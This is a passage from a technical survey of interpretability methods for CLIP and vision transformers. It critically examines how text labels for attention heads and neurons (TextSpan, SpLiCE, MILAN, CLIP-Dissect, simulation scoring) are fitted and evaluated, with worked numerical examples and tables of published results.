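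In this test, the researchers still took x(I), the strength of each neuron's effect on each image, from the network itself. The texts only had to reproduce what a neuron adds, so a list could score perfectly even if no reader could use it to guess which images activate the neuron.

The weights can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron's direction is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for ships and the second for cars. The pool contains "a ship" at (1, 0), "a car" at (0, 1) and "a car ferry" at (0.71, 0.71). The algorithm picks "a car ferry" first because it lines up best with the direction, even though the neuron might never respond to ferries in particular. The remainder is (0.1, −0.1), which "a ship" and "a car" match equally well, ignoring sign. If the algorithm picks "a car" next, the final sum is 1.13 × "a car ferry" − 0.20 × "a car". This sum reproduces the direction exactly,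 but it gives "a car" a negative weight even though the neuron pushes towards cars.

### Mixed lists

These are the first four texts for some neurons in layer 9, shortened, with a minus sign for negative weights.

| Neuron | Class descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; extreme weather; − bucket on a construction site; holiday service | snowy; frost; closings; advent |
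| 2914 | stretch limousine; pinstriped suit; celebrity caricature; Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome; yacht; cirrus; cabriolet |
| 1517 | chair with a foot pedal; − the breed's intelligence; − snow-capped mountains; graffiti on a train | bus; − filings; − percussion; wheelchairs |
| 974 | − a race; − a running dog; − fishing competition; hammerhead shark | runners; races; − dolphin; expiration |

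Neuron 4 is mostly about winter. Neuron 2914 has its strongest effects on photographs of cars and boats, and its list of words includes both, but its first four class descriptions don't mention boats. For neuron 974, "a race" has a negative weight in one list and "races" has a positive weight in the other, so the lists don't show whether the neuron adds races or removes them. Compensation between overlapping texts, as in the ferry example, could cause this, and so could the arbitrary sign of a principal component.

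Gandelsman and colleagues take the mixture as evidence that the neurons are polysemantic, and the photographs of cars and boats support this interpretation. But some of the mixture may come from the algorithm. Gentile and colleagues warn that choosing texts only to reduce the reconstruction error can produce an incoherent set. "Bullmastiff's neck folds" could describe a second thing the neuron responds to, or the algorithm could have chosen it only because it reduces the error left by "stretch limousine".

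The lists match the ten images on which each neuron has its strongest effect, but in the top 50 images the researchers began to see concepts missing from the first four descriptions. They also tested the directions without the lists. They took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name, positively or negatively, and averaged maps of where in the picture those neurons were active. The averaged maps sorted 78.1% of pixels correctly into object and background, compared with 76.5% for the earlier maps based on attention heads. The researchers also used the lists to design images that fool CLIP.

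Splitting neurons by head makes some of them more specific, but the lists of texts for these neuron-head pairs remain hard to interpret. Bu and Gandelsman found a butterfly neuron that, through one particular head, had its strongest effects on pictures of butterfly clothing. The three texts they show for this pair are "butterfly", "roses" with a negative weight, and "grizzlies". None of these is about clothing, which someone had to identify by looking at the pictures.

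### SpLiCE: a list for one image

Neuron lists can also be combined to describe an image. Gandelsman and colleagues took the layer 9 neurons with unusually strong effects on an image (between 29 and 59 in their examples) and added up each word's weights across those neurons' lists. The ten highest-scoring words related to the objects in the image and where they were. The top word usually came from only one or two neurons.

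A more direct method ignores the components and decomposes CLIP's final image vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, using a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". They took the most frequent words and phrases from the captions in LAION-400m, a large set of captioned images from the web, and dropped near-duplicates.

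SpLiCE allows only positive weights. A negative weight on "day" might mean "night", but one on "tiger" would be hard to interpret because "tiger" has no opposite. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Words and their antonyms had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, and adding "not" to a word gave a vector with a similarity of 0.87 to the original.

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the shortest list whose sum comes within a chosen distance of the image vector. Searching for it directly is impractical with 15,000 words, so the method minimizes

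‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

where z is the image vector, the columns of C are the word vectors, and w holds their weights. The first term penalizes a poor match and the second penalizes large total weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list.

When the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each word's weight is its dot product with the image vector minus λ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose "dog", "beach" and "ball" have dot products of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 with an image vector of length 1. With λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.35, 0.25 and 0, so "ball" drops out, and the weighted sum of the word vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the image vector. With λ = 0.1, all three words stay and the similarity rises to 0.80. It can't exceed 0.81 for any λ, because the rest of the image vector points in directions that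 the three words don't cover.

Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which a short list would be exact. It would be exact if images contained only a few concepts, and if CLIP recorded those concepts and ignored everything else, represented a combination of concepts by adding their vectors, and gave a concept the same vector whether it appeared in a picture or in words. They don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. To test whether CLIP combines concepts by addition, they placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and tried to rebuild the combined picture's vector as a weighted sum of the two images' vectors. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights were on average 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the rebuilt vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the actual one. The weighted sum therefore accounts for about 58% of the actual vector's squared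 length, so CLIP adds concepts only roughly.

### The gap between image and text vectors

The condition that pictures and words share the same vectors does not hold in CLIP. Two random image vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 on average, and so do two random text vectors, but an image and a text have an average similarity close to zero. The images lie in one narrow cone and the texts in another, which researchers call the modality gap. This is a serious problem for a method that allows only positive weights, because adding vectors from the text cone always gives another vector in that cone.

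SpLiCE deals with the gap by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescaling each result to length 1. This removes the overall offset between the cones and makes the average similarities all zero. After finding the weights, SpLiCE adds the average image vector back and rescales again.

Subtracting the average could also remove something worth describing. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words relate to photographs in general, so subtracting the average seems to lose little about what a particular picture shows. But anything common to all the images, such as being a posed photograph, will not appear in any image's list.

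### What a short list loses

Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of roughly 10 to 30 words, partly because earlier research found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. With 512 words, as many as the vector has entries, SpLiCE fully recovered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but few people would read a list that long. The table gives their results for lists of 20 to 35 words, followed by later tests by Peirone and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of ViT-B-32. In the last two rows, the score is the share of images for which the right caption ranks first.

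| Task | Tested by | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, common objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397, scenes | Bhalla and colleagues | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 92% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Peirone and colleagues | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| COCO, finding captions | Peirone and colleagues | 51.9% | 32.3% |
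| Flickr30k, finding captions | Peirone and colleagues | 67.2% | 36.4% |

The losses are largest when the task needs fine detail. A few words are enough to recognize a broad type of scene, but finding the right caption among thousands may depend on who is doing what to whom. ImageNet has many animal classes, and words like "dog" and "terrier" don't distinguish an American Staffordshire terrier from other terriers. When Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary, accuracy rose considerably.

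They also measured the cosine similarity between the rebuilt vectors and the originals. On this measure, their vocabulary was often no better than 15,000 random vectors, though it was far better for classification. They suggest that CLIP's vectors contain a lot of "non-semantic" information, such as lighting or camera angle, which a list of concepts shouldn't be expected to capture. This may explain part of the gap, but the class names show that some of the missing information is easy to put into words. SpLiCE's lists also include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP encodes at least some facts about the camera in a form that words can describe. And if the aim is to describe everything CLIP encodes about an image, a list that leaves out non-semantic information is still incomplete.

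A word can also be faithful to the vector but wrong about the picture. For ImageNet's kimono class, SpLiCE's seven highest-weighted concepts included "doll", although all the photographs showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues see this as a sign of bias in CLIP or its training captions. If so, the list is useful because it describes the model's representation rather than the photograph.

A neuron's list describes something fixed in the network, so the same list applies to every image. SpLiCE makes a new list for each image and describes only the final embedding, so two models that computed the same embedding in different ways would get identical lists. A reader can learn how CLIP represented one photograph from perhaps 20 words, whereas describing a single layer's neurons with 128 texts each would take hundreds of thousands of texts.

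### Can better concepts recover the loss?

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed vocabulary makes some reconstruction error unavoidable. They assume that image vectors are built from a set of true concepts, and prove that the total error is at least σ × δ. Here δ is the smallest possible mismatch between those concepts and weighted sums of the vocabulary's words, and σ is larger when all the concepts contribute strongly to the image vectors.

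The proof is sound, but it probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's losses. It allows sums of any number of words, with negative weights too. Fifteen thousand word vectors almost certainly span a 512-dimensional space, which would make δ zero. SpLiCE also recovers all of the accuracy when it uses 512 words, which suggests that the vocabulary is rich enough. The losses come from keeping the lists short and the weights positive, which makes the lists readable.

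Zhao and colleagues instead learn the concepts from the image vectors. They find the main directions of variation, then rotate them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. At similar numbers of concepts, this reconstructed the image vectors with higher cosine similarity than SpLiCE. The method labels each direction with the texts that match it best, but the reconstruction score doesn't test these labels, so they can be inaccurate even when the score is high. The top images for one direction, chosen at random from 50, showed screws, but its texts included "Picture with two drumsticks", "Close-up of bassoon reeds" and a description of a screwdriver set.

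GRACE, a method from Peirone and colleagues, keeps a fixed vocabulary and trains a network to choose the weights. It is designed to preserve how similar images are to one another rather than to match each image vector exactly, and a learned rotation brings the sum of word vectors closer to the image vectors. On ImageNet, GRACE scored 48.0%, about five points above SpLiCE but 14 points below CLIP. Peirone and colleagues also measured how well the rebuilt vectors preserved CLIP's original predictions, whether right or wrong, and GRACE scored 60.2 out of 100 compared with 51.3 for SpLiCE.

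SpLiCE lost less accuracy on video clips. Peirone and colleagues used Perception Encoder, a newer model that also matches images and text, and a vocabulary of 700 concepts. With about 42 concepts per clip, SpLiCE reached 79.0% accuracy at picking the right clip out of five from different videos, compared with 84.9% for the original vectors.

Peirone and colleagues also measured how closely each method's judgements of similarity between videos matched people's. Comparing GRACE's concept weights gave a correlation of 56.3 (where 100 is perfect agreement), while comparing Perception Encoder's own vectors with the videos' captions gave 51.7. They conclude that the concepts keep the relevant information and filter out noise. That may make the concepts more useful for comparing videos, but if the model relies on the "noise", a description that omits it is more plausible than faithful.

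## Does a close fit show that the texts say what the component does?

A close fit shows that the vectors of the chosen texts cover the directions in which a component's output varies, but not that the words describe the component. With 60 texts per head in ViT-L-14, almost any choice of texts would fit fairly well. The fit also relies on numbers copied from the head, and quite different texts can fit the same head. Short lists give better evidence, as do checks that involve no reconstruction, such as whether a text can be used to pick out matching images.

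### Sixty directions out of sixty-four

Each head's bottleneck of 64 numbers limits what the test with 60 texts can show. The running vectors in ViT-L-14 have 1,024 entries, and each layer divides this width equally among its 16 heads, which gives 64 per head. A head's output can therefore vary in at most 64 independent directions, plus perhaps two more from its share of the bias and the normalization shift.

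This count follows from the model's dimensions, and Gandelsman and colleagues do not report it. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) provides an indirect check. Its method learns one weight for each principal component of every head and MLP layer, or about 43,000 weights for this model. With 64 components for each of the 384 heads and 768 for each of the 24 MLP layers, the total would be 43,008.

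TextSpan projects every candidate text onto this small space, and any sixty independent directions span all but about four of its dimensions, whatever the texts mean. Sixty random directions would recover 60/64 of the head's variance on average, or 94%. Ten would recover 16%, and thirty 47%.

The advantage of ChatGPT's sentences over random vectors is more informative when the lists have only 10 texts, because the number of dimensions can't explain it there. This result is the best reply to the objection about dimensions, and a real finding about CLIP.

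Random vectors are a fairly weak baseline because Gandelsman and colleagues drew each entry independently, whereas CLIP's text vectors bunch together and vary more in some directions than in others. A stricter test would use meaningless vectors with the same spread as the sentences' vectors. If the sentences still fit better, their advantage would have to come from the particular sentences and not from the general shape of CLIP's text space. The comparison with common English words is a partial version of this test, because those vectors also come from the text encoder, and the sentences fit better than they did. But many of the most common words on the web don't name anything visible, so they may be a weak baseline too.

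Short lists also leave a lot out. In the late layers of the vision transformers that Basile and colleagues studied, the first principal component explains only about 10% of a head's variance on average. No later component can explain more than the first, so any five directions, including those of five texts, explain at most about half on average. A role name like "Shapes", based on the first five texts, therefore typically reflects less than half of the head's variance, and possibly much less.

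### Naming an axis is not predicting a position

Each text in a TextSpan list names an axis, and for each image the reconstruction copies the position of the head's actual output along that axis. With 60 texts for each of 64 heads, it copies 3,840 numbers per image to rebuild an image vector of only 768 numbers. The texts are the same for every image, so everything specific to the image comes from the copied numbers.

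Suppose a head's list includes "a photo taken in the winter", and the model is given a photograph of a decorated Christmas tree in a living room. The position of the head's output along the winter axis might be strongly positive because of the tree, or close to zero because there is no snow. The reconstruction would be equally good in both cases, since it copies the position from the head. A reader with only the list and the photograph would have to guess which it was.

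A list of axes also can't show which combinations of positions along them occur. For example, two axes are enough to reproduce every point on a ring, but their names don't show that the middle is empty. Basile and colleagues compared two estimates of how many dimensions a head's outputs occupy. One counts the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, which fits a flat space around the outputs. The other uses the distances from each output to its nearest neighbours and can follow a curved surface. The first estimate keeps rising through the layers, but the second peaks around the middle layers and then falls. So in the late layers, where TextSpan works, the outputs seem to lie on curved surfaces that fill only part of the space around them.

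The neuron lists of 128 texts have the same weakness, because the strength of each neuron's effect also came from the network. Having a second network rebuild an activation from a written passage alone avoids this weakness, but success wouldn't prove that the passage is true either.

The reply is that people can predict something from the texts. The images with the highest positions along a text's axis mostly matched that text, and the heatmaps highlighted the relevant patches. A close fit doesn't guarantee either result, so both are independent evidence that the words relate to what the head does.

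Both checks have trouble distinguishing labels that usually apply to the same images. For example, suppose TextSpan labels a head's axis "Photo taken in Paris, France", but the axis actually represents iron towers. The top images would probably still show the Eiffel Tower, and the heatmap would still highlight it. To tell the labels apart, researchers would need photographs of Parisian streets with no tower and of similar towers in other cities.

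### Would another run choose the same texts?

Since many different sets of texts can fit the same head, TextSpan's particular choice may not be stable.

Basile and colleagues reran TextSpan on the same model with the same pool of sentences. Comparing their lists with the original ones gives a rough idea of how stable TextSpan is.

| Head | Original first five texts | First five texts in the later run | Shared |
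|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | the letters F, V, D, T and X | 5 |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | Cyprus; Ontario; Rio de Janeiro; Arizona desert; Scottish highlands | 3 |
| Layer 20, head 8 | Rioja; Borneo; vibrant urban energy; Icelandic glaciers; oceanside scene | Galápagos Islands; Norway; evocative beauty; vibrant urban energy; a skirt | 1 |

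The difference may come from using other images, since TextSpan's choices depend on the outputs it is given. It made no difference for the letter head. For the location head, some of the places changed but the theme stayed the same. The third head kept only one text, and neither list entirely fits the name Basile and colleagues give that head, "Scenery". Three heads are too few for a general estimate, but the pattern makes sense. When a head has a clear theme, TextSpan has many similar sentences to choose from, so swapping one for another does little harm.

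The purpose of the second run was to compare TextSpan with orthogonal matching pursuit, the algorithm behind the neuron lists. Orthogonal matching pursuit describes one vector at a time, so the researchers applied it to the first principal component of each head's outputs, whereas TextSpan used the outputs in full. Each algorithm chose five texts per head. The researchers then calculated

agreement = | similarity of the two sets − μ | / σ

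where μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool, and σ is the standard deviation. A score near zero means that the two sets are no more alike than TextSpan's set and the pool in general. The letter head scored almost 5, and the two algorithms gave it extremely similar texts. Layer 20, head 8 scored much lower. Its two sets were clearly different, although they had some broad themes in common. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis, presents the same experiment again and reaches the same conclusion: one component captures nearly all of the role of some heads, while the roles of others are spread over several.

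So high agreement shows that the first component dominates a head's list, not that the texts are correct. The two algorithms are closely related. Basile and colleagues prove that TextSpan is a slightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, which extends the single-vector algorithm to many vectors. Both algorithms also used the same sentences and text encoder, so a flaw in the sentences or the encoder would affect both results in the same way. The score also ignores the sign of the difference, so two sets that were unusually unlike each other would score highly too.

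Agreement was lower when the researchers used the second principal component. They scored only 7 of the 64 heads above 2, and 37 below 1. Some drop is natural because the second component is, by definition, what the first leaves out. But the texts also suggest that a head can have more than one role. For the letter head, orthogonal matching pursuit selected the letters G and J for this component, followed by Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth.

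The "Letters" label might also describe only part of what the head does. TextSpan describes what a head adds to the class token, but the head also updates the patch tokens. For the patch tokens, the first component's texts were about a natural landscape, futuristic technology and the Egyptian pyramids, along with "An irregular shape" and "italic text". Texts about single letters appeared only with the second component. The next layer uses the updated patch tokens, so the label alone would not fully describe what this head passes on.

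The best support for the labels in this work comes from a different experiment, in which Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on thirteen other sets of images. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out for each set. Layer 23, head 10, whose texts are about numbers, stood out on both handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. The components of a head with texts about shades of gray differed sharply between ImageNet and a set of grayscale sketches. The researchers picked these heads after seeing the results, so they aren't a fair sample, but the comparison didn't use TextSpan and its results still fit the labels.

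### How consistent are a head's labels?

A head's list of texts can be stable even if the texts have little in common. *Pruning the Paradox* measures how well they fit a single concept with its Concept Consistency Score. ChatGPT suggests a label for the head's first five texts, three other language models judge whether each text fits the label, and the score is the number of texts that all three judge to fit. To check these judgments, one of the researchers rated 100 texts by hand and agreed closely with the models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

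The table covers the last four layers of five CLIP models. It gives the results as numbers of heads, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and training data | Heads | Score 0–1 | Score 2–3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 48 | 6 | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 64 | 11 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
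| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 64 | 3 | 21 | 19 | 21 |

The texts fit their labels best in ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, the model that Gandelsman and colleagues studied most closely, but even there all five texts fit the label for only a third of the heads. Most heads have a theme with one or more exceptions, and few have no theme at all.

A full score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the labels are very vague. Of the 13 heads with a full score in ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, four are labeled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would fit almost any caption. In the larger LAION-2B model, layer 21, head 5 also has the label "Descriptive" and a full score. Most people would probably see nothing in common among the texts for this head in the original TextSpan results, which describe an inquisitive facial expression, typographic patterns, a big object, a reflective landscape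 and a burst of motion.

Other labels are clear but don't distinguish one head from another. In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, nine of the 16 heads with a full score are labeled "Locations". Unless those nine heads do the same thing, the label leaves out how they differ. The entanglement scores in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* also suggest that a model with more coherent heads doesn't necessarily have more distinct ones. ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B has a larger share of full-score heads than OpenAI's ViT-L-14, but its entanglement is much higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.36.

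Still, the labels aren't arbitrary. *Pruning the Paradox* reports that silencing the heads with location labels in a ViT-B-16 model reduced its accuracy at recognising where a photograph was taken from 22.81% to 14.09%. Silencing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. "Locations" is therefore a fair summary of what those heads contribute as a group, though it doesn't fully describe each one.

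### What accuracy doesn't measure

Zero-shot accuracy depends only on which class name matches an image best. Suppose a terrier image scores 0.30 for "terrier" and 0.25 for "beagle" before reconstruction, and 0.20 and 0.19 after. CLIP still gives the right answer, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the image vector has changed considerably and the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.01.

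Basile and colleagues showed how much of a model can be removed without lowering its average accuracy. For each of ten datasets, they kept the 5% of heads (about 19 of 384) whose outputs correlated best with the full output, and set everything else to zero, including all the MLP layers. These are some of the results for the LAION-trained ViT-L-14, rounded to whole percentages.

| Dataset | Full model | Selected 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads |
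|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 82% | 80% | 38% |
| SUN397, scenes | 74% | 70% | 27% |
| DTD, textures | 63% | 59% | 29% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 54% | 74% | 25% |
| Average of all ten | 70% | 71% | 33% |

Average accuracy stayed about the same after the researchers removed 95% of the heads. This is partly because a large gain on handwritten digits offset smaller losses on other datasets, and because the researchers selected the heads separately for each dataset. But the result shows that a reconstruction can match the original model's accuracy while missing most of what went into the model's output.

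Accuracy does detect the loss of information that a task needs, as the results for random heads show. It also measures something people care about, whereas some of the variance in a head's output may not affect anything CLIP is used for. The 72.77% score is therefore good evidence that the 60 directions per head keep most of the information that separates ImageNet's classes.

Other tasks may need different information. In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, silencing the 16 heads with a full consistency score lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten everyday categories only from 86.94% to 86.29%, and accuracy on pet breeds rose slightly. On the dataset for identifying where a photograph was taken, accuracy fell from 31.91% to 23.21%. Someone who tested only on everyday objects or pets would have concluded that these heads hardly mattered. A reconstruction from texts could similarly lose information that only some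 tasks need, so it needs testing on several tasks, with the variance explained reported alongside the accuracy.

### Models without a text space

Everything so far depends on CLIP having text vectors to compare with. Vision models such as DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT have none, so *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* uses a linear map from each component's contribution into CLIP's space.

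The label now depends on both the component and the map. If a component responds to stripes, and nearly everything striped in the images used to fit the map is a zebra, a map that sends the "stripes" direction to CLIP's "zebra" direction would fit those images very well. The component would get the label "zebra", and the mistake would show up only on images of other striped things, such as shirts or deckchairs.

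A map can also lose information. If a model's output has 1,024 numbers and CLIP's joint space has 768, any linear map from the first to the second must send at least 256 independent directions to zero. No text can describe a component's activity along those directions. Even when the spaces are the same size, CLIP may not represent some of what the other model has learned, in which case CLIP's space has no suitable direction for it.

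Evidence suggests that such maps often work. Basile and colleagues cite several studies in which a simple linear transformation was enough to align separately trained models. The work on models beyond CLIP also used its mapped components to find images from text descriptions, draw heatmaps and reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. A map that scrambled the components' meaning would be of little use for any of these tasks.

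But a map can match whole image vectors well and still distort individual components, if the errors cancel when the components' contributions are added. How well the map fits probably also depends on which models are involved. Maiorca found it harder to align vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2, with models trained to classify images. Researchers could check the map by fitting it on two different collections of images and seeing whether each component keeps its label.

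## How well do descriptions predict when a neuron is active?

A short label usually fits the images or texts that activate a neuron most strongly, but it often fits the rest of the neuron's activity much less well. A label's apparent quality therefore depends on the test's inputs and scoring method. Many popular scoring methods give a correct label nearly the same score as a version of it that is far too narrow or broad.

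To test a neuron's label, researchers have a person or a model read it and predict which inputs activate the neuron, then compare the predictions with the real activations. Unlike the reconstructions of attention heads, this test doesn't require copying anything from the network. Most results so far come from image classifiers and language models. CLIP appears mainly as a tool for labelling other networks.

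### Three ways to write a label

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a captioning model to describe neurons the way people do. For each of about 20,000 neurons, they collected the 15 images that activated it most, marked the active regions, and asked three people what the regions had in common. The neurons came from seven networks, including image classifiers, image generators and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Their method, MILAN, drafts 50 captions for a neuron's top regions and keeps the one with the highest value of

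log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would caption those regions d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. Subtracting the second term, with λ = 0.2, penalizes captions that would fit almost any neuron.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without using human descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each concept in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words, fits each image in a collection. It then runs the network being labelled on the same images and gives each neuron the concept that best fits the 100 images that activate it most, with a penalty for concepts that also fit other neurons' top images. It labelled all the neurons in five layers of the ResNet-50 classifier in about four minutes, compared with almost an hour for MILAN.

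In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, along with its activation on each token.

All three methods choose the label based on strong activations. If fire hydrants activate the dog-and-hydrant neuron only half as strongly as dogs do, the activations used to choose the label might not include any from hydrants.

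### Agreement with people

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's captions with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four image classifiers left out of its training data, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. Network Dissection, an older method that picks from a fixed list of labels, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN's captions are therefore closer than Network Dissection's labels to what people write, but Hernandez and colleagues present this as a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. In one example, people described a neuron as responding to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN missed the cupcakes.

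The human descriptions are a doubtful standard because the annotators saw only the top 15 images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this kind of comparison measures how well a caption matches the most activating images, which may not represent what the neuron does overall. Oikarinen and colleagues add that it assumes each neuron has one correct description, which is unlikely for a polysemantic neuron.

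Researchers can also show people a neuron's label alongside the images that activate it most and ask whether they match. Oikarinen and Weng did this for CLIP-Dissect with ten images per neuron. Two evaluators rated the labels of 500 neurons from two image classifiers, counting a match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5, and the average was 0.655. In a larger study on a crowdsourcing site, the average rating was 3.57 out of 5. A small set of randomly chosen words got 2.61, so the raters were fairly generous.

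Suppose the 20 photographs that activate the dog-and-hydrant neuron most are all of dogs. In a test that uses only those 20, "dogs" gets a perfect score, although dogs account for only 60 of the neuron's 100 firings. "Outdoor scenes" also gets a perfect score, since every photograph that activates the neuron was taken outdoors. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this popular test measures only recall, and only among the strongest activations. It can't detect a label that is too broad, because it includes no images that don't activate the neuron.

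Oikarinen and Weng also looked further down the ranking. For the most interpretable neurons, the labels matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and top 5% were only slightly related to the label. Color labels fit these lower-ranked images better than object and place labels did. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable. If only 50 of 50,000 images show a kayak, at least nine tenths of the top 1% must show something else, and a perfect kayak neuron might hardly respond to those images.

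Testing a description only on a neuron's top ten or twenty images out of tens of thousands leaves out most of the activity that matters, even if strong activations matter most to the model. The earlier work on CLIP's neurons gives some support for focusing on strong activations, since each neuron mattered for accuracy on fewer than 2% of images, but ten or twenty images are far less than 2% of the total.

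### Neurons with a known answer

In the last layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so its correct label is the name of that class. Oikarinen and Weng used these known labels to test CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. When they gave the method the 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from, it picked the right one for 95% of the neurons.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. Accuracy fell to 46% with the small photographs of CIFAR-100 in place of ImageNet's, and to 16% with ImageNet's photographs but plain cosine similarity for matching words to neurons. When the method had to choose from 20,000 common words instead of the class names, its labels had an average similarity to the correct names of 0.53, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.28 for MILAN's labels and 0.30 for Network Dissection's.

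One result suggests that CLIP-Dissect can do more than describe the images that activate a neuron most. With images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of the 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. It could do this because CLIP's scores for a breed's name vary across pictures of other things, and the neuron's activations vary in a similar way.

Testing on the last layer has a drawback, because each neuron there was trained to detect one named thing. Neurons in the hidden layers were not trained this way, so they may not have a correct label. In the study with two evaluators, labels for one middle layer of a scene classifier scored only 0.41.

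FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), addresses the lack of known answers by testing interpretability methods on functions that come with a correct description. Researchers can then show that a description is wrong, not just that two methods disagree. But good results on these functions carry over to real neurons only if real neurons behave similarly.

### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues tested their labels by prediction. A second model, the simulator, reads the label and a piece of text and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

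correlation = average of (a − ā)(s − s̄) / (σₐσₛ)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages, and σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they are unrelated.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons with high-scoring labels were not very interesting. Labels written by people scored better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable model to write the labels, or had GPT-4 revise the labels after thinking of counterexamples.

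These numbers come from using a 2023 language model to label a 2019 one, and newer models may well write better labels. Feldhus and Kopf list nine later studies that still use simulation scoring.

A low score is hard to interpret because the label may be wrong, the simulator may have applied it badly, or the neuron may have no short description. A high score can also mislead, since it may reflect the simulator's own ability to spot patterns, as Feldhus and Kopf point out.

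The choice of test inputs also affects the score. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of strongly activating excerpts and random ones, and such a mixture can raise the score without any improvement in the label. If we treat the dog-and-hydrant neuron as either on or off, a simulator that predicts "on" for every dog and "off" for everything else has a correlation of about 0.69 over all 1,000 photographs. On the top 20 photographs plus a typical random 20, the correlation rises to about 0.95, because the random 20 contain on average less than one of the hydrants that activate the neuron, and so the mixture leaves out nearly all the evidence against the label.

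Something similar seems to have happened with the real labels. Huang and colleagues audited GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of top and random excerpts.

### Detection scoring

Predicting an exact activation for every token takes a lot of computation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced tests that need less, for the features of sparse autoencoders. In one of these tests, detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and a set of texts, then predicts whether each text activates the feature.

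The same test works with photographs. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of photographs that do and don't activate the dog-and-hydrant neuron, and applies each label correctly. The table gives the share of right answers when the activating photographs are chosen at random and when they all come from the top 20.

| Label | Random activating photographs | Top 20 only |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 79% | 99% |
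| dogs or fire hydrants | 99% | 99% |
| outdoor scenes | 72% | 72% |

The test clearly separates "dogs" from the better label with a random selection, but not with the top 20. "Outdoor scenes" scores surprisingly well in both columns, given that the neuron fires on only one in six outdoor photographs.

Labels that are slightly too broad are even harder to catch. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature. But if the non-activating texts are chosen at random, very few will contain "stop", so a judge using that label will rarely make a mistake. EleutherAI notes that simulation scoring also favours broad labels. A simulator could mark "stop" as active in every context and still get a high correlation.

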